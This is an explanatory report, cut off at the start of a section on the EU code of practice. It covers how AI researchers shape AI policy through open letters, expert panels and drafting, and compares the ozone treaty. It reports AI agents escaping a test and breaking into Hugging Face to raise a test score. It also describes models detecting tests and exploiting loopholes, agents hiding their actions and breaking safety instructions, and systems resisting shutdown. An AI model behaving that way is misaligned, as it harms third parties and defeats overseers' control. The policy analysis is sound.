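# How far AI researchers shape AI policy, and which guardrails states and companies have adopted

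## What counts as influence, and what counts as a guardrail

AI policy consists of the promises, standards and laws that limit how companies and states develop, release and use artificial intelligence. For about a decade, AI researchers have tried to shape it by publicly warning governments, sitting on official panels, helping to draft rules and putting pressure on their own employers. How much they have achieved depends a good deal on what counts, because a minister may quote a scientist and then do nothing, and a company may publish a policy and later drop it.

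An AI researcher is a person with technical expertise in building or testing AI systems who works in a university, a company or a government body. The term excludes economists, lawyers and campaigners, even when they ask for the same rules. Most of the disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, which usually come from a few companies. A guardrail is any promise, policy or law meant to limit the development, release or use of AI, from a paragraph on a company's website to a statute with fines.

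### What researchers have to bargain with

University researchers influence policy through their reputation. Officials and journalists give weight to someone with a long record and no product to sell, and governments turn to such researchers when they want a document that people will trust. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, led the 96 experts who wrote the International AI Safety Report for a group of governments. But a professor cannot hold back a model's release and will rarely see a model before the public does. Academic research is also not fully independent of industry. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, depends heavily on industry money.

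Researchers inside a company have leverage because frontier models need people with scarce skills, and they can decline a project, resign or organise their colleagues. They also know things that outsiders do not. But their employer pays them, has a say in what they publish and can usually go ahead without any one of them.

Government testers have access to models, sometimes before release, which lets them contradict a developer's account of what a model can do. How secure that access is depends on the law behind it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, so a developer can in principle withdraw.

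### Where advice can matter

Advice can make a difference when officials first notice an issue, when someone drafts a rule, when a legislature or company adopts it, and when an authority enforces it. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next, so a warning can get heavy newspaper coverage without adding a clause to any rule.

Technical knowledge is most obviously useful in writing the text of a policy. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report certain safety test results for any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Few people outside the field could have proposed that number. Adoption depends more on votes and elections. Bommasani contrasts two American vice presidents at the international AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris spoke of addressing the full range of AI risks, and in 2025 J.D. Vance said he had come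 to talk about opportunity instead. That change would be hard to trace to a research finding.

Experts can become important again once a law is in force. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models (the EU's legal term for models that can do many different tasks and go into many products) to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". The legislators did not settle what the state of the art is, so whoever defines it decides much of what developers have to do.

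### Telling influence from coincidence

If a researcher recommends a rule and a government later adopts something like it, the sequence alone proves little. A careful investigator would compare the text before and after the advice to see what changed. They would also check who else wanted the change, since a large company's lobbying may be enough to explain a clause. Otherwise, they could mistake regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry steers rules or their enforcement to its own benefit, for deference to experts. To count as influence, the change also has to survive the final vote and later amendments, and still be there when someone first applies it to a case.

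The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, set out a fuller procedure for studying the influence of experts of any kind. The investigator identifies the experts, works out what they believed from early publications and testimony, traces their dealings with decision makers, and looks for credible alternatives that their advice closed off. Haas recommends relying mainly on comparison, both between countries where the experts were active and countries where they were not, and between policy before, during and after their activity.

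The alternatives that researchers closed off are worth examining because the final text does not show them. If researchers talk a drafting committee out of a bad idea in its first week, comparing published versions will understate their influence. Their influence is just as easy to overstate. A seat on a panel is weak evidence of it by itself because, as Haas points out, decision makers sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and can spread the blame to them if it fails.

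### From statement to enforced rule

Guardrails differ most in what happens to someone who ignores them. Harrow AI, a company invented for this example, is building a model that might help a novice break into a bank's network.

- **Public statement.** A group of professors publishes a letter arguing that nobody should release such a model without an outside test. Harrow owes them nothing.
- **Voluntary commitment.** Harrow promises on its website to have an outside laboratory test every new model before release. If it skips a test it may suffer some embarrassment, but no authority can compel it to keep the promise.
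- **Binding rule.** A legislature makes the test a legal duty, with a fine of up to $10 million. The rule is binding from the day it takes effect, even if the regulator never opens a case.
- **Enforced rule.** Harrow releases a model untested, and the regulator fines it $2 million. An order or a lawsuit against Harrow would count as well.

A guardrail may not go through these steps in order, or at all. A legislature can pass a law without waiting for promises, and it can later repeal that law. A law that has never been enforced can still have an effect, since a company may comply because it expects to be fined otherwise.

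An older case suggests that turning a promise into law can matter a good deal. In the 1970s, the United States and Europe both faced warnings that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, might be destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols in 1978, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95%, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Most European governments settled for symbolic measures such as voluntary emissions codes, and Europe overtook the United States as the dominant source of CFC emissions. The ban probably does not explain the whole drop in American production, because shoppers had already responded to the warnings by cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half.

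### Epistemic communities

Haas used the idea of an epistemic community to explain why governments sometimes follow experts on matters like AI policy. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

Beliefs about causes distinguish an epistemic community from an interest group. Haas argues that the community's members would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their account of the problem, whereas a lobby would carry on. A whole profession is not an epistemic community either. Economists share methods, but only a subgroup such as the Keynesians also shares a programme. By the same reasoning, AI researchers as a whole are a profession, and any epistemic community among them would be a smaller group that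 shares one diagnosis and one set of aims.

Officials who do not understand a technical problem may be unable to tell what is in their own country's interest, and they often turn to experts only when there is a crisis. The experts then explain the causes, narrow the options and help develop the policy. Their influence tends to last if they get posts in ministries and international secretariats. It is weakest when they split into rival camps, because the outcome then depends more on politics than on technical merit.

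Haas's theory concerns political influence, and a community can be influential and wrong. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of the research that followed covered only groups of scientists, and did so through single cases. A single case can show that experts mattered once, but not how often they fail.

### The ozone treaty as the favourable case

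In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Industry fought the idea for a decade. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed states to research and left restrictions to later protocols. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set binding limits. Haas's case study, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), credits a community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers, who had their greatest effect by influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer.

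The Montreal Protocol was signed six months before hard evidence against CFCs arrived in March 1988. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the treaty rested on unproven theories. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and most scientists regarded the seasonal hole over Antarctica as an anomaly. But the negotiators had a common assessment, which about 150 scientists from various countries had worked on for more than a year. Benedick calls an accepted body of data and analysis the prerequisite for a deal. Grundmann, in *Ozone and climate*, goes further and argues that ambitious policy does not require scientific consensus. The dates support Grundmann insofar as the treaty came before proof, but they do not contradict Benedick's point about shared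 data.

Scientists were not alone in wanting the treaty, which reduces their share of the credit. Sunstein attributes American support to a domestic cost-benefit calculation. President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, and by Sunstein's account the country would have gained even by acting alone. DuPont had spent some $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s. In 1986 it revived that programme and broke with the rest of the industry to support international limits. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005), many observers suspected that DuPont wanted to capture the market for replacements. European governments had the same science but resisted for years. Benedick recalls finding an official European Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem,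 a French producer.

Still, the economists' estimate of more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165 depended on the atmospheric scientists being right about CFCs. The science therefore seems to have been a necessary part of the argument, and costs and benefits seem to have decided which governments acted on it early. The climate treaties support the same conclusion. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, from which it expected high costs and small benefits. Yet research on carbon dioxide and climate had gone on for many decades. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) contrasts this with ozone science, which developed late and was swiftly followed by protection.

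The way Haas drew the boundary of the community also poses a problem. UCLouvain's chart of its members, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Benedick and a second State Department official alongside Molina and Rowland. If Benedick, the chief negotiator, belongs to the community, the finding that it influenced the American position is partly true by definition. Treating a government AI tester's own decisions as proof that researchers sway governments would be circular in the same way.

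The treaty does very well on survival, because none of its 197 parties has withdrawn and states have expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

### How far the ozone conditions hold for AI

Expert agreement is the condition that AI meets least well. Researchers disagree about how large and how near the dangers are, and Bommasani finds no established process for forming a common view on policy. The International AI Safety Report collects evidence and can record agreement where it already exists, which is a more modest task than forming a common view. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, partly modelled on its climate panel. Researchers also disagree on narrow questions, such as whether the amount of computing used in training is a good enough proxy for risk to put in a law. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that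 the literature contrasts the unified international response to the bombing of Hiroshima with the lack of such consensus on AI risks.

People who want to fix this disagree about how. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relays a proposal for several complementary scientific reports, because states differ in their priorities and expertise. Bommasani worries that parallel efforts would fragment the field. But critics of the climate panel have argued that pressing for consensus led it to play down extreme outcomes in its reports, and extreme outcomes are where AI experts disagree most. If the ozone history is a guide, a shared assessment of the evidence might be enough, and that is easier to reach than agreement on what will happen.

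The cost of reducing AI's risks depends on the guardrail. Testing a model and reporting accidents presumably cost a large developer little compared with training it, but stopping the training means giving up the product. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists identifiable alternative technologies among the conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success, and nobody has a substitute for AI that does the same job without the danger, as there was for CFCs. Researchers will therefore probably win duties to test and report more easily than limits on what companies may build.

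*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that controlling AI would take more coordination than successful arms control did, and that no global authority can enforce compliance. The second point is weaker than it seems, because no world government enforced the Montreal Protocol either. Sunstein argues that states complied because the important ones gained by it. The harder problem for AI is that a state may expect to lose by restraining its own companies while its rivals don't restrain theirs.

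CFCs and frontier AI are most alike in having few producers. Falkner describes a small group of large CFC makers, thirteen of which founded joint programmes to test substitutes, and a rule on frontier AI would likewise need to cover only a few companies. The similarity is weaker outside the frontier, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists faster development, more varied actors and more immediate competition as differences from environmental problems. Having few producers also gives each one a lot of influence in negotiations. DuPont wanted broad participation in the treaty partly so that production would not move to countries outside it. An AI company could support binding rules for a similar reason, and it would then be hard to say whether the government had listened to the researchers or to the company.

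## Open letters and public warnings

Since 2023, researchers' advice has become harder to tell apart from their employers', because different people now sign the public appeals. Nonprofit groups organised the best-known letters of 2023 and 2025, and university researchers were the most prominent scientific backers. In 2026 the appeals came mainly from company employees and chief executives. Anyone can publish such a letter without a government's invitation, but governments don't have to respond.

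### The appeals of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

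No major developer announced a pause, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, that July. The letter had more effect in Brussels. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published a reply. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention and promised rules for it. They were already amending the act, so the letter may only have strengthened their position.

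In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers would have had no good use for a pause in 2023. In his view, the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but the signatories had proposed to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, which did not require a dangerous model.

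The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023 that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It requested no policy. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and had just left Google, signed it. So did the heads of the three leading companies, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address that September. Britain announced the first international AI safety summit eight days after the statement was published, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the three company heads six days before publication, so the summit can't be attributed to the statement alone.

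In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for developing it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. No government adopted the ban. The requirement for scientific consensus would be hard to apply because the field has no established process for deciding when a consensus exists.

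### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By this they meant AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted governments to have the option to slow development later, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

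The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the number of signatures later passed 1,300. An early count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. OpenAI's total later reached 394, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. These are small minorities, but they include an unusual number of senior people.

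Although individuals signed the letter, it was also not fully independent of the companies. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

That wording was vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either that summer's security breaches or the replacement of humanity. Thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but defends it, arguing that a blunter letter would have lost signatures. The signatories wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to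 have no plan.

The letter did not prompt the introduction of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of frontier models. Two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had introduced it five days before the letter. *Congress moves at tech pace* traces the bill to a discussion draft from seven weeks before its introduction. The letter was more likely a response to the disclosure on 21 July that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

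### The executives' appeals

Anthropic had already gone further than its employees later did. According to Axios, on 4 June 2026 it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

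By 12 September Amodei wanted the slowdown itself, and gave two reasons in an essay that day: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The essay proposes three steps.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
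2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented.

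On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which outlines a possible law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, set out what the law would contain:

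- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would have roughly employee-like access inside every frontier company.
- A much stronger model would have to wait before it could help to build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
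- Capability thresholds would stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety and security had not kept up.

Anthropic adopted its own waiting period but set it at 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The difference also illustrates Amodei's argument for legislation, that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk.

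On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The memo suggests using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the memo leaves open where the first limit would be, who would check, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, but a legislator could not write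 the memo into a bill as it stands, and Amodei's outline would be much easier to convert.

Some critics object to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning it when its chief executive proposed to slow it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". A slowdown could preserve the leader's position, but Amodei's plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, which a company seeking only protection from competitors would be unlikely to request.

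### The response in Washington

Trump dismissed the September push for limits as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President Vance was cautious, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. On 29 September the president and the companies signed a voluntary accord that left each company responsible for its own safety. Trump told a reporter that the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves "because they're outstanding people."

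On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have required developers to give a new AI Safety Board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He said he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws.

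VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *AI leaders beg* that there were still no new federal laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The appeals may still have had some effect. Amodei notes that the White House accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the administration had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both resemble parts of the September plan. However, the accord's steps are voluntary, and diplomats could have come up with the hotline without reading the essay.

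### The letter against autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons shows what can become of an open letter over a decade. On 28 July 2015, eleven years before "Pacing the Frontier", AI and robotics researchers published a letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. They asked for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. They warned that such weapons would be cheap to mass-produce and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Thousands of researchers signed, including Russell, Bengio, Hinton, Hassabis and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook.

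The letter added the profession's support to an existing campaign against autonomous weapons, a subject already on the diplomatic agenda. Human Rights Watch had called for a ban in 2012, and in 2013 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms such as blinding lasers, agreed to discuss the matter in Geneva. The phrase "meaningful human control" also came from a British campaign group, Article 36. But some researchers had been involved from early on. The roboticist Noel Sharkey co-founded a committee for robot arms control in 2009, and Russell addressed the Geneva meeting in April 2015.

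The talks then moved slowly. A formal group of government experts first met in 2017, and in 2019 the states endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. The convention works by consensus, so a few military powers could hold up a treaty that most countries wanted. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on the subject. Russia was one of the three states that voted against.

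On 21 November 2026 the governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text and that states have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the experts meet their deadline, the text will arrive thirteen years after the researchers' letter. The Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits, also came thirteen years after the first scientific warning.

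### What researchers disagree about

Many of the people who agreed about weapons disagree about the danger from AI itself. Russell has argued for years that nobody knows how to specify a machine's goals completely. A capable enough system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist being switched off and to gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. To address such risks, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton, Russell and colleagues, calls for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics, and for governments to be ready to license frontier developers and restrict what their systems may do.

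LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers fears that AI will cause human extinction absurd. He argues that the desire to dominate evolved in social animals and does not follow from intelligence. He also regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level AI, and expects engineers to build later systems with safe objectives from the start. In the meantime, he argues, regulating research would hurt open-source developers and concentrate power in a few companies.

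Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different objection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that even very capable AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, and that people will have many chances to keep control along the way. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI. In 2023 they called the pause letter misleading because, they said, speculative dangers distracted from present ones such as reliance on inaccurate tools.

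The Hugging Face break-in counts against one part of LeCun's position, because agents built on existing methods attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. They did so to get a better test score, with no apparent wish to dominate anyone. The break-in counts less against the position of Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend the kind of resilience Hugging Face showed when it detected and contained the intrusion by itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

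Surveys suggest that most researchers fall between these camps. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%, and between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more, depending on the wording. About 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About 70% of them opposed halting research on human-level AI until full control was possible. The two surveys suggest that most of the field would have agreed with a letter asking for more safety work, but not with a letter asking for a halt. Both predate the events of 2026, so opinion may have changed.

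### Disagreement, vague requests and rivals

Eleven years after the weapons letter, no binding rules exist, even though LeCun and Russell both supported the letter and its request was specific. Military rivalry explains this outcome much better than disagreement among researchers does, and a procedure that lets a few states block the rest also contributed.

Disagreement among researchers does not explain the American response of 2026 very well either. Trump alleged a conspiracy, Sacks alleged self-interest, and Cruz objected to the bill's design. None of these arguments depends on whether LeCun or Hinton is right. Disagreement probably did more harm by making the letters vague, since a text that both Carroll and Ball could sign was unlikely to contain a deadline or a penalty.

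Vagueness mattered most for the May 2023 statement and "Pacing the Frontier", which gave legislators almost nothing to enact. But clarity alone was not enough. Companies ignored the March 2023 letter even though it included a date and a threshold, and one senator stopped Warner's bill, which had deadlines in days and hours.

Fear of rivals best explains the refusal to slow down. The July signatories said that no company or country would slow down alone because of competitive pressure. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if the United States paused and China did not, the danger might come from Chinese models instead. Cruz also described AI as a race with China. Even a testing requirement creates some competitive disadvantage. Warner's 45 days is slightly longer than the six weeks by which Anthropic delayed training its next model. According to Parekh, Amodei considers six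 weeks a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Congress also did not require accidents to be reported within 30 days, although reporting one takes very little time. Part of the explanation may have nothing to do with AI. ABC News points out that a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has also stalled repeatedly, even though it involves no dispute about human extinction. Warner's explanation was that Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment".

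Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that they would try to regulate AI and that the administration would veto the result. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Researchers will probably still disagree by then, so if a bill like Warner's passes, their disagreement was probably never the main obstacle.

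## Expert panels and seats at the drafting table

Governments also ask researchers for advice. Some of these official advisers only summarise the evidence for officials, while others draft the rules.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023. They wanted a shared account of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them. Bengio chaired both editions, which came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

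According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 people wrote this second edition and had full discretion over its content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to comment on drafts. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also sent comments, which the writers could accept or reject.

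The contributors hold very different views. Hinton and Russell were senior advisers, but so was Narayanan, and Kapoor was in the writing group. The report does not claim to represent each contributor's opinion. Still, people who disagree about extinction were willing to work on one account of the evidence, which is roughly what the ozone negotiators had. Its main findings were:

- AI had improved quickly at mathematics, coding and working autonomously, though it still failed at some simple tasks.
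- Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.
- Criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in cyberattacks. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.
- Safety tests before release had become less reliable, because models could more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in it.
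- Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary.

In their report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. Bengio and colleagues do not say which mistake is worse, because the report's stated purpose is to support policymaking by bringing the evidence together, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. This restraint probably also helps to keep governments with very different policies involved. However, it makes the report's influence hard to detect, since there is no proposed clause to look for in later laws.

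An annual report also dates quickly. The second edition covers research published before December 2025 and says that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control. Five months after publication, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People stopped the agents, so the break-in does not refute that judgement, but a government relying on the report would have had little warning.

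### The UN panel

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit, which includes jobs, human rights and culture. The General Assembly created it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and for shorter briefs as the panel sees fit.

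UN bodies chose 40 experts for an artificial intelligence panel from more than 2,600 candidates. When Secretary-General António Guterres put the list to the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

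The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the report's central problem as the risk that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, which is much the same as the evidence dilemma. The panel's mandate kept it from urging governments to act, but Guterres told them "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported.

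On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, which dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to a loss of control: the AI has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment allows it to. All three were present that summer. The panel found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

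Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel turned a company's negligence into a technical mystery. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that existing liability law would be reason enough to act without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. The panel did discuss liability, and it attributed the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training and access. But the emphasis matters even though the document makes no recommendations, because a minister who thinks the model was at fault will probably fund research, while one who blames the company is more likely to turn to a regulator or a court.

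### A consensus process at NeurIPS

The field has no established process for forming a common view on policy, so Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to organise one, starting with pilot projects. NeurIPS had more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, so it could include far more of the field than an appointed panel can, and policymakers would recognise its name.

The model for expert panels is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities and can set out competing interpretations.

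Bommasani expects two objections. The first is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that a good process would show the disagreement, and that agreement on particular topics would still be useful. This seems right for narrow questions, such as whether a certain test reliably detects a dangerous ability. It is less convincing for a question like whether to ban superintelligence, because the answer also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. The second objection is that policy is not NeurIPS's business. Bommasani answers that the conference already sets norms for the field, for example by reviewing the ethics of papers, and that laws will shape AI whether or not researchers contribute.

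NeurIPS's dependence on industry is a bigger problem. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage it much as it manages conflicts of interest in paper review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, while a rule on frontier models affects the employers of much of the audience.

### State committees and the federal consortium

American states have set up many panels that make recommendations on AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had created AI committees and that 18 of these had published reports. It compared the reports with a catalogue of risks from the research literature and found that they stressed benefits more than risks, discussed risks briefly and vaguely, and only partly covered those in the catalogue. Evidently, an official request for expertise does not guarantee that the research gets into the report.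 California's 2025 expert report, which fed into a state law, is an important exception.

In February 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department created a much larger group, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, in which more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits would help the new AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) develop guidance on testing AI. Members could contribute research and comments through working groups on subjects such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but they could not decide what the institute worked on or published. No company had to follow the guidance.

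*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer, 2025) uses the consortium as one of two case studies of how research reaches policymakers. The case studies suggest that researchers have to build relationships with officials and practitioners, under very uneven conditions, as well as follow the common advice to "translate" their findings into simpler language. The consortium's later history fits this conclusion. Wired reported in March 2025 that the government had sent members a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness among the skills expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". A new administration now controlled the agenda, and it changed the priorities even though the members' research had stayed the same.

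### Drafting the EU code of practice

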